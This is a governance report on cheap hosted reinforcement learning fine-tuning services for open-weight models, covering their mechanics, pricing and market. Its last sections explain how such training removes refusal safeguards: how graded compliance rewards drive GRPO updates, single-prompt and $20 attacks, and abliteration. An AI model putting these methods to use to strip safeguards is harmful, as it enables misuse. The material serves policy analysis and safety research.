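# Governing cheap hosted reinforcement learning fine-tuning services for open-weight models

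## How a hosted reinforcement learning fine-tuning service works

A hosted reinforcement learning fine-tuning service trains an existing language model further on a customer's behalf. The customer supplies tasks and a rule for scoring answers, and the provider supplies the hardware and runs the training. Ramp, which sells finance software, used the provider Prime Intellect to build a small model that finds answers in spreadsheets for Ramp's existing spreadsheet assistant. Intel Capital, an investor in Prime Intellect, reports that the model has 35 billion parameters, beat Anthropic's Opus at spreadsheet search, and ran 27% faster than Anthropic's smaller Haiku at a far lower cost.

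An investor's figures warrant some caution, but the job is typical of this market. *Own your intelligence*, an announcement by the rival provider Fireworks AI, reports that the legal software company Harvey used reinforcement learning to raise an open model's score on a test of long legal tasks from 10.8% to 19.7%. Factory, another Fireworks customer, trained two small add-ons to catch secrets such as passwords, one to flag them and one to clear false alarms.

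The training steps are the same whether the task is benign or harmful. A customer could, for example, reward a model for complying with requests that its makers trained it to refuse. A provider's options for responding depend on which steps it carries out and which it leaves to the customer.

### Open weights, safeguards and LoRA

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how probable each possible next token is. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

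Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, usually for a narrow purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer provides example answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning suits tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write.

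Developers use the same techniques to train in safeguards, which are behaviours that limit misuse, such as refusing dangerous requests. These safeguards are stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, not in a separate program, so further training can weaken them whether or not the customer intends it.

Most hosted services do not alter the original weights at all. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves everything else frozen. Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind the service Tinker, gives the arithmetic for combining the two afterwards:

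$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{base}} + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$W_{\text{base}}$ is one of the model's original tables of weights. $B$ is a tall, thin table and $A$ is a short, wide one, and their product has the same shape as $W_{\text{base}}$. The rank $r$ is the width of $B$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. If $W_{\text{base}}$ measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, $A$ and $B$ together hold 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many, and training changes only those.

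A full model takes up gigabytes and a LoRA add-on megabytes, according to Thinking Machines Lab's export guide. One copy of the base model can serve many add-ons, which makes renting practical because a provider can load a large model once and let many customers train against it together. *MARLaaS* (2026) describes a system for this kind of shared training. The system batches many customers' add-ons while the model is generating answers, which is the slow phase, and keeps the weight updates light so that different customers' jobs can interleave. The paper found that simpler arrangements left the chips badly underused, above all when the model had to wait for outside tools in the middle of a task. Sharing also lets providers charge by the token instead of by the hour.

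Thinking Machines Lab believes that LoRA performs as well as training the whole model in many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. The company sells a LoRA-only service, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the customers' results above at least show that an add-on can change a model's behaviour a good deal.

### One training cycle

In a task like Ramp's, the prompt is a spreadsheet and a question about it, such as how much was spent on travel in March, and the customer already knows the answer.

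The model answers the prompt several times. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities that its weights assign. Each answer is called a rollout. A rollout may be a few lines of text for a simple question, or a sequence of actions for an agent, such as opening a file, running a search, and reading the results.

A reward function then scores each rollout. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 04*, which trains a model on school arithmetic, the reward function is a few lines of code. They extract the number the model wrote in a marked box, compare it with the known solution, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Where there is no exact answer to check, a second model can score the rollout.

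A raw score is a poor guide by itself, since getting an easy question right is less informative than getting a hard one right. Older methods dealt with this by training a second network to predict how well the model would do on each prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, drops the second network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning methods for reasoning, gives the formula for the advantage of answer $i$:

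$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out the last term for a group of $G$ answers:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Suppose the model answers the travel question four times and gets it right on the first and last attempts, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, every squared distance is 0.25, the average of those is 0.25, and its square root is 0.5. A right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The four advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which would shrink them to about ±0.87.)

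In the last step, the training software updates the weights. It assigns every token in an answer that answer's advantage, then calculates and applies small changes to the weights that make the tokens of good answers more probable and those of bad answers less probable. Nobody has to mark where a wrong answer made its mistake. Over many prompts, habits that tend to appear in right answers become more common.

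GRPO also limits how far one update can go. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the new weights divided by its probability at the time the model produced it. For each token the method maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, for instance, a token in a good answer earns nothing further once it has become 20% more probable than it was. The standard version adds a penalty (the KL term) for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. That penalty is there for stability, but when the reference is the original model it presumably also preserves some of the behaviour that the reward function ignores, refusals included. The arithmetic tutorial does without it. On a service where customers write their own training loop, including it or not is up to them.

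The tutorial also departs from the formula by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 then give advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, half those from the full formula. The difference is larger when a group is lopsided. If one answer in eight is right, the full formula gives it an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38, while subtraction alone gives +0.875 and −0.125. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats the effect of the division as a bias of GRPO, because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

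If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often. The tutorial starts with a small model that solves about 7% of the problems, and each cycle samples eight answers to each of 16 problems, for 128 rollouts. In the first cycle, all eight answers scored the same in 56% of the groups. Those groups were dropped, leaving 56 rollouts to train on. Ten cycles later, accuracy had hardly changed, as expected for so short a run.

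OpenAI warns its customers more bluntly that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve at it through reinforcement fine-tuning. This kind of training makes a model do more often what it already does occasionally. The limit also applies to misuse. If a model refuses in every rollout, a customer who rewards compliance has nothing to reinforce. The customer can get around this by first fine-tuning the model on a few example answers, since the main services offer supervised fine-tuning through the same interface.

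### Tinker and its four calls

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, announced Tinker on October 1, 2025. The service began as a private beta and was free at first (Crouse, 2025, *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*). On December 12, the company ended the waitlist and opened Tinker to everybody (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker* announcement, December 12, 2025).

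Tinker is an API, a set of commands that a customer's program sends over the internet. The program is a short Python script that runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that training requires. According to the overview in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation, the customer supplies the data, tasks, scoring and training loop, and Tinker carries out the exact computation that the script specifies. The customer can switch to another model by changing one line of the script. The API has four main commands.

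- `sample` sends a prompt and asks for a number of answers. The service runs the current version of the model and returns the rollouts, along with the probability that the model gave to each token.
- `forward_backward` sends text back for training, with the advantages attached. The service runs the model over it and computes the gradients, which record how each trainable weight should shift.
- `optim_step` applies the accumulated gradients to the add-on. The customer sets the size of the step.
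- `save_state` stores a checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained weights, so that training can resume later.

In each cycle of the arithmetic tutorial, the script saves the newest weights so that the rollouts come from the latest version of the model, then calls `sample` for all 16 problems at once. The answers come back to the customer's machine, where the script scores them, computes the advantages and throws out the groups with no signal. It sends the rest to `forward_backward`, calls `optim_step`, and starts again.

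The reward function stays on the customer's computer. Tinker receives the prompts, the answers and a number for each token, but not the rule that produced the numbers. Customers can withhold more by using their own loss function (the formula that training minimises), which a variant of `forward_backward` accepts, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* reference page. When that function runs on the customer's side, the server receives only the target tokens and a set of weightings.

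Tinker saves checkpoints in different formats for different uses, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints*. `save_state` saves the weights and the optimizer's running averages, so a later run can resume exactly where the last one stopped. Another call saves only the weights, for generating text on Tinker's servers, and a third exports the weights for download. The files are small. In one sample listing from Thinking Machines Lab, a checkpoint for generating text is 102 megabytes and the matching one for resuming training is 306 megabytes. A customer can also publish a checkpoint, which lets any other Tinker user load it.

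### Services that run the scoring themselves

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, which trains one of the company's closed models, gives the customer much less control. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes an example job that trains a model to answer security questionnaires. The customer uploads a file of questions with reference answers, and a grader assembled from types that OpenAI supports. Half the score depends on whether the model's verdict (yes, no or needs review) matches the reference, and half on a second OpenAI model's rating of the written explanation, from 0 to 1. OpenAI then generates the answers, runs the grader and updates the weights.

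The training file has to pass an automated screening before training starts, which OpenAI says is for product safety. The customer uses the finished model through OpenAI's API.

Prime Intellect's service, Lab, falls between the two. The customer packages a task as an "environment", which holds the data, the tools the model may use and the measures of success. Prime Intellect runs the rollouts in that environment, scores them with the customer's rubric and trains a LoRA add-on with its own open-source software. Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab* (2026) shows that a customer can launch a run with an eight-line settings file that specifies the model, the environment, the number of steps and a few other values.

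| Step | Tinker | Prime Intellect's Lab | OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | Customer | Customer | Customer, subject to automated screening |
| Generating rollouts | Provider, each time the customer's script asks | Provider, inside the customer's environment | Provider |
| Writing the reward function | Customer | Customer | Customer, from supported grader types |
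| Running the reward function | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Computing advantages and loss | Customer decides how | Provider | Provider |
| Updating the weights | Provider, on the customer's call | Provider | Provider |
| Using the result | On Tinker or downloaded | On Prime Intellect's servers | Through OpenAI's API |

In all three designs, the customer defines what counts as a good answer. OpenAI holds that definition in a form its staff or software could read, and so does Prime Intellect when the rubric is inside the environment, but Thinking Machines Lab never does.

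The design that gives the provider the fullest view is disappearing. When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning on its o4-mini model, it admitted only verified organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. It is now closing its fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job have been unable to start one since May 7, 2026. Since July 2, the same has applied to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to create jobs on January 6, 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended already, because o4-mini is the only model that supports it and OpenAI scheduled o4-mini to shut down on October 23, 2026.

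Fireworks has moved the same way for other kinds of training. Its managed service, in which customers uploaded a dataset and wrote no training code, no longer accepts new supervised or preference training jobs, and Fireworks points customers to a migration guide. Amazon is an exception. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* explains that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock runs reinforcement fine-tuning jobs on open-weight models from an uploaded training file, using commands copied from OpenAI's.

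### The market in late 2026

Tinker's interface has become something of a standard. Fireworks offers a shared "serverless" service that it advertises as Tinker compatible, and its documentation describes the same loop, in which the customer's machine computes rewards and shared GPUs do the heavy computation. Baseten sells a product called Loops whose main calls have the same names as Tinker's. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes a training server that also has a compatible interface. A customer who has written a training script for one of these services should be able to move it to another without much rewriting, which could weaken any control that only one provider adopts.

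The models on offer are close to the best that anyone has published. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that Tinker started with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20, some on the day of their release. By November 2026 the Llama models were gone, and the list in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* ranged from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 2.8 trillion. The list also included Nvidia's Nemotron, DeepSeek, GLM and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, as well as a few base models, which have had no training in conversation or instruction-following and so have little refusal behaviour to remove.

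Thinking Machines Lab develops its own models as well as providing the fine-tuning service Tinker. On July 15, 2026, it released Inkling, which uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token. The company published the full weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and opened fine-tuning on Tinker the same day, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Unusually for a provider, it could have offered hosted fine-tuning for Inkling first and published the weights later, or never, a choice it doesn't have with Qwen or Kimi because other companies had already released them.

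Prime Intellect offered a smaller range of models when Lab left beta on May 7, 2026. It had 14 models from Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Qwen, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The company says hundreds of users ran more than 10,000 training jobs during the beta.

Signing up is easy nearly everywhere. Tinker and Lab are open to anyone. Fireworks requires an account and an API key, and until December 7, 2026, it is letting customers train one 30-billion-parameter model free, without a credit card, according to Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Training*. Larger jobs on Fireworks are harder to set up. Its serverless training supports only LoRA, and by default an account can run up to eight jobs at once. Customers who want to retrain all of a model's weights need dedicated hardware and must first talk to Fireworks staff to get it.

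Technical skill is less of a hurdle than it was a year ago. Fireworks supplies instructions that coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex can follow to set up and launch a training run, and Thinking Machines Lab writes its training recipes for agents as well as people. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a demonstration from the model's release in which the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling planned the job, generated the training data and the test, ran the training through Tinker and loaded the new weights. Customers do not need much data either. Fireworks tells them that fewer than 100 prompts are often enough for reinforcement learning, provided there is a way to score the results.

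Tinker, Fireworks and Baseten all let customers download their checkpoints. A Fireworks customer can download the add-on in a standard format, download the open-weight model it belongs to, and merge the two on their own computer. The merged model can then run on any machine with enough memory, without the provider's involvement.

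## What a training run costs and what hosting saves

A modest reinforcement learning run on a hosted service costs tens to hundreds of dollars. For a small model, someone with the right skills can do the same run for less on a rented GPU, so customers are mostly paying to avoid setting up and running the hardware. When a provider turns a customer away, the customer loses only what hosting would have saved them, which may be very little for a skilled customer with a small model.

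### What the customer pays for

Thinking Machines Lab charges Tinker customers per million tokens, at three rates. "Prefill" covers reading the prompt, "sample" covers generating the answer, and "train" covers running the text back through the model to compute gradients. In reinforcement learning the customer usually pays for an answer twice, once when the model writes it and again when the service trains on it.

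All three rates depend on the model, particularly on how many parameters it uses for each token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Inkling is one of these and uses 41 billion parameters per token. Qwen3.8-27B is a "dense" model, which uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. The two cost about the same to fine-tune on Tinker, although Inkling has 36 times as many parameters in total.

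The customer also has to run the reward function. Checking an arithmetic answer with a few lines of code costs almost nothing, but having a second model grade each answer adds token charges.

### The price of one run

An example run of 30,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, produces 30 million tokens. With eight answers per prompt, it needs 3,750 prompts. The costs below use Thinking Machines Lab's November 2026 rates and do not yet include the prompts.

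| | Inkling (975 billion parameters) | Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 30 million tokens | 30 × $4.68 = $140.40 | 30 × $1.005 = $30.15 |
| Training on 30 million tokens | 30 × $5.61 = $168.30 | 30 × $0.737 = $22.11 |
| Total | $308.70 | $52.26 |

On other models on the same service, the run would cost $25.38 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and $1,710 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would cost $75 on Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in November. That is less than a quarter of the price on the original Inkling. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the newer model is also much more capable.

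Prompts of 200 tokens would add 6 million tokens of reading and, if the script sends each prompt back with its answer, 6 million tokens of training. On Inkling, that would raise the total by $44.88 (6 × $1.87 plus 6 × $5.61). The actual increase would be a little lower, because each prompt here gets eight answers and the service takes 80% off the price of reading a prompt it has recently processed.

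Discarding answers lowers the bill. If the script dropped nine out of 16 groups because their scores were uniform, as in the first cycle of the arithmetic tutorial, the customer would still pay $140.40 to generate answers on Inkling but only $73.63 to train on the rest, for a total of $214.03. Each dollar would then buy much less learning.

Using a model to grade the answers would raise the Qwen bill by almost a third if Inkling 2 Small read 1,500 tokens for each answer (the question, the answer and some marking instructions) and wrote a 100-token verdict. At Thinking Machines Lab's rates for ordinary use of the model, reading 45 million tokens at $0.30 per million would cost $13.50 and writing 3 million at $1.00 per million would cost $3.00, for a total of $16.50.

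Agent tasks are far more expensive because the model rereads the whole history before each step. An agent that takes 20 steps, writing 500 tokens and receiving 500 tokens of tool output at each, would write 10,000 tokens and read 190,000. With the discount for text already processed, one attempt on Inkling costs about 8.5 cents for reading, 4.7 cents for writing and 11.2 cents for training. The total is about 24 cents an attempt, compared with 1 cent for an answer in the simple run, and 30,000 attempts would cost about $7,300.

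A project also tends to need several runs, since the first reward function or learning rate is rarely the best. But a customer may need far fewer than 30,000 answers, and researchers have removed a model's safeguards for about $20.

### Doing the same run without a provider

The software for self-run training is free, so the costs are hardware and labour. Prime Intellect publishes the training code that its own service uses, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists four open-source packages that could run Inkling on the day of its release.

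Huynh (2026) estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing* that, for small models, Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as the raw GPU time. Huynh was writing for Beam, which sells GPU computing and so competes with Tinker for these customers. By this estimate, the GPU time for the $52.26 Qwen run would cost between $13 and $26.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Assume that a data-centre GPU rents for $4 an hour and, with a 4-billion-parameter model, can generate 5,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous answers and train on 10,000 tokens a second. Generating 30 million tokens then takes 6,000 seconds and training on them takes 3,000, for a total of two and a half hours and $10. Loading the model, waiting for scores and saving checkpoints might double that. Real speeds vary a good deal with the software settings, but they would have to be several times lower before the rented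 GPU cost more than Tinker.

The small model also fits on hardware that many people own. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 8 gigabytes, and a high-end gaming card has 24 gigabytes or more. If the card is a fifth as fast as the data-centre GPU, the run takes 12.5 hours. A computer drawing 600 watts would use 7.5 kWh, which costs $1.50 at 20 cents per kWh. Buying a $2,000 card just for this would pay off after about 40 runs, but someone who already has one pays only for the electricity.

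Four billion parameters is small, so a refused customer who trains at home may have to settle for a weaker model, though this limitation is easing. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes a model released in November that has about 26 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token. Some of its layers process each token three times, so it behaves like a larger model. Thinking Machines Lab distributes it with most of its weights compressed to four or eight bits, which makes it small enough to run on a good gaming card. Training an add-on for it would take somewhat more memory than running it.

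The weights of Inkling itself take up 1.95 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nvidia's H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory and a server usually holds eight of them, so a copy for training would barely fit on two servers. A third server could generate the answers from a compressed copy. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4*, the download page for the four-bit version, lists servers with H200 or B300 chips as compatible hardware.

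Three such servers contain 24 GPUs and would cost $96 an hour at the same assumed rate. Tinker's $308.70 charge would pay for 3.2 hours. To finish in that time, the cluster would have to generate and train on about 2,600 tokens a second, which an experienced team could probably manage. A crash or a few hours of configuration would wipe out any saving. Huynh also finds Tinker cheap for large mixture-of-experts models and for experiments run in bursts.

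However customers do the training, they start from weights that the developer spent far more to produce and that anyone can download for free. The main reinforcement learning run for Inkling 2 Small used 2,048 GPUs for nine days and produced more than 17 million rollouts, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model's release. At $4 per GPU-hour, that stage alone would cost about $1.8 million.

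### Money, skill and failed runs

For the small model, then, hosting saves no money and may cost $25 to $40 more per run. For Inkling, hosting costs about the same if the run goes perfectly and saves money if anything goes wrong.

The larger savings are in labour. Thinking Machines Lab says that before Tinker, fine-tuning a model required hiring an infrastructure team, finding GPUs, setting up software libraries and debugging failed runs. The company has a reason to emphasise the difficulty because it sells the alternative, but Tinker's first users were AI researchers experienced in this kind of training who could have run their own GPUs and chose to use the service instead.

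Hosting also shifts the cost of some failures from the customer to the service. A rented cluster costs $96 an hour even when it is doing no useful work, so the customer pays for the time spent finding out why two servers won't communicate. A Tinker customer pays for tokens, and the service assigns the hardware and recovers from errors automatically, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch. Thinking Machines Lab has since moved Tinker to newer GPUs twice without interrupting customers' training.

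Other failures cost the customer the same with or without hosting. If the reward function encourages the wrong behaviour, or the learning rate is so high that the model's answers become incoherent, the provider will still run the job and charge for it. The customer must still design the task, collect the data and notice when a rising score doesn't reflect real improvement.

So the effect of refusing service depends mainly on the customer. An engineer who wants to retrain a 4-billion-parameter model loses perhaps an afternoon and ends up paying less. Someone who has never managed a GPU server and wants to retrain Inkling could lose weeks and a few thousand dollars, or give up. The number of people who would give up is much harder to estimate than the price of a run.

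### Agents that do the fine-tuning

Either route also takes less human skill than it used to, because AI agents can now do a good part of the work. When Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small, it demonstrated the model fine-tuning another one, Qwen3.5-4B. The data company Proximal had built the task, which was to make Qwen better at forecasting series of numbers such as temperatures and visits to Wikipedia pages. According to 智东西, Inkling 2 Small had a budget of 12 hours and $500 on Tinker, and it finished in 4 hours 17 minutes for $426. The fine-tuned model's error was about 15% lower than the original's on data from August and September that was not used in training.

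Inkling 2 Small started by writing a test and preparing training examples. It then found and fixed a mistake: eight supposedly separate forecasts all used the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. It tried both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning made Qwen overconfident and lowered its score. Inkling 2 Small dropped reinforcement learning, added more recent data and trained the final checkpoint with supervised fine-tuning alone.

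It is therefore weak evidence that an agent can get good results from reinforcement learning unaided, but better evidence that an agent can do the tedious parts of a fine-tuning project, including recognising failed approaches. The $426 bill was about eight times the price of the 30-million-token run on the same model, and presumably a fair share went on attempts that Inkling 2 Small discarded. It was still much less than a human specialist would charge for the same job.

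Models from several companies have this ability. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can train a small language model to improve on set tasks. Thinking Machines reports scores of 31.9% for Inkling 2 Small, 36.8% for GLM-5.3-Flash, 31.5% for Kimi K3 and 30.5% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The same announcement also reports results for writing fast low-level GPU code, which is part of the infrastructure work that a hosted service spares its customers. Given ten hours, Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54 out of 69 problems, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

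Anyone can also download the agent. *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-comparison site ModelIndex, lists the model as open-weight since November 9 and available from five companies, starting at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. So a provider that refuses to train a customer's model can't stop the customer from using an agent to help train it elsewhere.

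The November demonstration took place on Tinker, where the hardware already worked. On a rented server, an agent would also have to install the software, fit the model into memory and recover from crashes. If agents learn to do more of this reliably, hosting will save users less, and refusing to host someone's training run will do less to stop them.

Better starting models also reduce the cost. Thinking Machines Lab trained several models on an investment analysis task built from public earnings calls, using the same data and algorithm for each. Inkling 2 Small needed 75 steps to match what its predecessor, Inkling-Small, achieved in 200, and it is also cheaper per token. The 30-million-token run costs $95.10 on Inkling-Small, while three-eighths of that run (75 of 200 steps) costs about $28 on Inkling 2 Small. If each step uses the same number of tokens on both models, the price of reaching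 that level of performance has fallen by about 70%.

### What legitimate users gain

Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, has published the most detailed account of a business using Tinker. In its first project, it used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", rewarding the model for giving a high probability to what actually happened. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the model's score on a set of questions from the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 38.6 to 45.8, matching the best general-purpose models of the time. Answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. At current prices, the 30-million-token run would cost $47.31 on gpt-oss-120b.

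The company's second project trained Inkling 2 Small to do the research as well as the forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that the resulting agent is roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort and costs one-fifteenth as much per forecast. Mantic tested it on 200 questions about events after the model's training data ended. The low price let Mantic produce 100,000 forecasts of how large American companies' revenue and earnings would respond to 50 political and economic scenarios. Both accounts appeared on the provider's own website and are likely to show Tinker at its best, though they describe the difficulties with unusual openness.

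Mantic chose Tinker partly because it could handle thousands of rollouts at once, which would be hard for a small company to arrange by itself. Most of the difficulty it describes came from work that no provider does. It began with about 848,000 resolved questions from three prediction sites and kept 3,900 after removing duplicate, irrelevant and poor-quality ones, so it used language models to generate 45,000 more from the news. The agent's research tools could return only information available on the date of each question. Requesting that information from outside services during training would have taken about nine years under their usage limits, so Mantic built its own databases, including a 1.32-terabyte copy of Wikipedia's revision history.

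The reward function was also hard to get right. In Mantic's simulations, an overconfident forecast beat a well-judged one 60% of the time, even though the well-judged forecast scored higher on average. Training on single outcomes can therefore reward overconfidence, which appeared when Inkling 2 Small tried reinforcement learning on Qwen. To counter this, Mantic based part of the reward on a reference forecast from several leading models. A company with this much invested in data and scoring could probably move to its own GPUs if it had to, though it would lose time.

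Academic researchers usually have less money and fewer engineers. MIT researchers developed a method called self-distillation fine-tuning, in which expert demonstrations guide a model as it learns from its own answers. On a test of tool use, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 42.9% before training, 63.2% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% with the new method. Thinking Machines Lab offers a ready-made recipe for the method, so other research groups can try it on Tinker without a GPU cluster or engineers to maintain one.

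## How fine-tuning removes safeguards and what it adds to dangerous capability

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by stopping it from refusing harmful requests or by making it better at the harmful tasks themselves. Removing refusals is cheap and has worked on nearly every open-weight model that researchers have tried. Improving harmful capabilities is harder. In the most ambitious published attempt, OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars, but they barely improved their model's hacking ability.

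A customer turned away by a hosted fine-tuning service can easily remove a model's safeguards elsewhere, because doing so takes very little training. Losing access to a good service might be a bigger setback for a customer trying to add dangerous capability, which takes expert data, skill and longer training runs.

### Why a reward for compliance undoes safety training

Safety training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge. The developer rewards refusals to a range of harmful requests until refusing becomes the most probable response to similar requests. The model keeps the chemistry and programming it learned earlier, because it needs them to answer harmless questions too.

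Reinforcement learning can train a model either to refuse or to comply, depending on the reward function. If a customer's reward function scores compliance above refusal, the kind of update that installed the safeguard starts to remove it.

GRPO can weaken safeguards even in a model that refuses every time, as long as some refusals score higher than others. A group of identical scores gives no training signal, but graded scores can separate one refusal from another. Suppose that three out of four answers decline flatly and score 0, while the fourth gives some general background before declining and scores 0.2. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so GRPO turns this small difference into a large advantage of about +1.73 for the fourth answer and −0.58 for the others. Answers like the fourth become more common, some of them go further towards answering, and the process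 repeats.

To remove safeguards with supervised fine-tuning, a customer needs harmful example answers, which someone has to write or get from another model that doesn't refuse. Getting these answers is the most laborious part of that older attack. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so the customer needs only some requests that the model would normally refuse. The customer's files may therefore contain no harmful answers for a provider to find.

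### Experiments on refusals

Older fine-tuning attacks were already cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Lermen and colleagues, who used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment that removed safeguards with only ten examples and less than $0.20 of training through OpenAI's API. The method worked on the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as the open-weight Llama 2, so hosted fine-tuning has had this problem for years.

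Reinforcement learning makes the attack stronger and reduces the preparation it needs. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the safeguards from five models with 64 prompts and no example answers. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, removed them from 15 language models with a single prompt each. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) ran an attack on Tinker and put the cost as low as $20.

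| Experiment | Models | What the score measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Share of answers that a judge model gave the worst rating, 5 out of 5 | 8.87% | 96.01% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, one of 15 models | Share of harmful requests answered on the benchmark Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | Average harm rating from a judge model on three benchmarks | 1.9 | 66.6 |

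The three scores measure different things, so the table can't show which attack is strongest. But each shows a large change from the starting point.

The 8.87% starting figure for HarmRLVR is a little misleading because one of the five models, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason, had received no dedicated safety training. Before fine-tuning, that model already gave the worst-rated answers to between 24% and 34% of harmful requests, while the other four averaged 3.8%. Fine-tuning raised the rate to about 90% or higher for all five models on both of the paper's benchmarks.

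Liu and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, with harmful answers supplied, and reached a success rate of 85.05%. Models trained this way often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer, whereas those trained with reinforcement learning treated harmful requests as routine questions. With only 10 to 20 prompts, the success rate was still at least 89%. Qwen3-8B, one of the two reasoning models, was the hardest to change, apparently because it considered the ethics of a request in its written reasoning before answering.

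The one training prompt in Microsoft's experiment was fairly mild and didn't mention violence or crime. After training on it, GPT-OSS-20B answered at least 60% of the requests in each of Sorry-Bench's 44 categories of harmful request. The model's refusals probably share a common mechanism, so weakening it for one topic weakens it for the others. The effect was smaller on StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests, where the same model's score rose from 0% to 46%.

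Russinovich and colleagues compared their single-prompt method with abliteration, a technique that finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Abliteration involves no training run, so it doesn't require a fine-tuning service. The researchers scored each method by multiplying its success rate by the share of general ability that the model kept. Averaged over the models, the single-prompt method scored 79% and abliteration 69%. For GPT-OSS-20B, abliteration did slightly better on three of the five safety benchmarks and much worse on the other two.

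A ten-point advantage is not much for a provider to withhold, especially since the researchers downloaded abliterated versions that other people had already published for each model family. Someone who only wants an older 8-billion-parameter model that doesn't refuse can probably find one ready-made.

Microsoft's team has not released its code publicly but offers access on request for legitimate research. In its account of the work, Microsoft stresses that current safety training reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. It advises anyone who fine-tunes a model to test its safety as well as its performance afterwards.

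### The attack on Tinker

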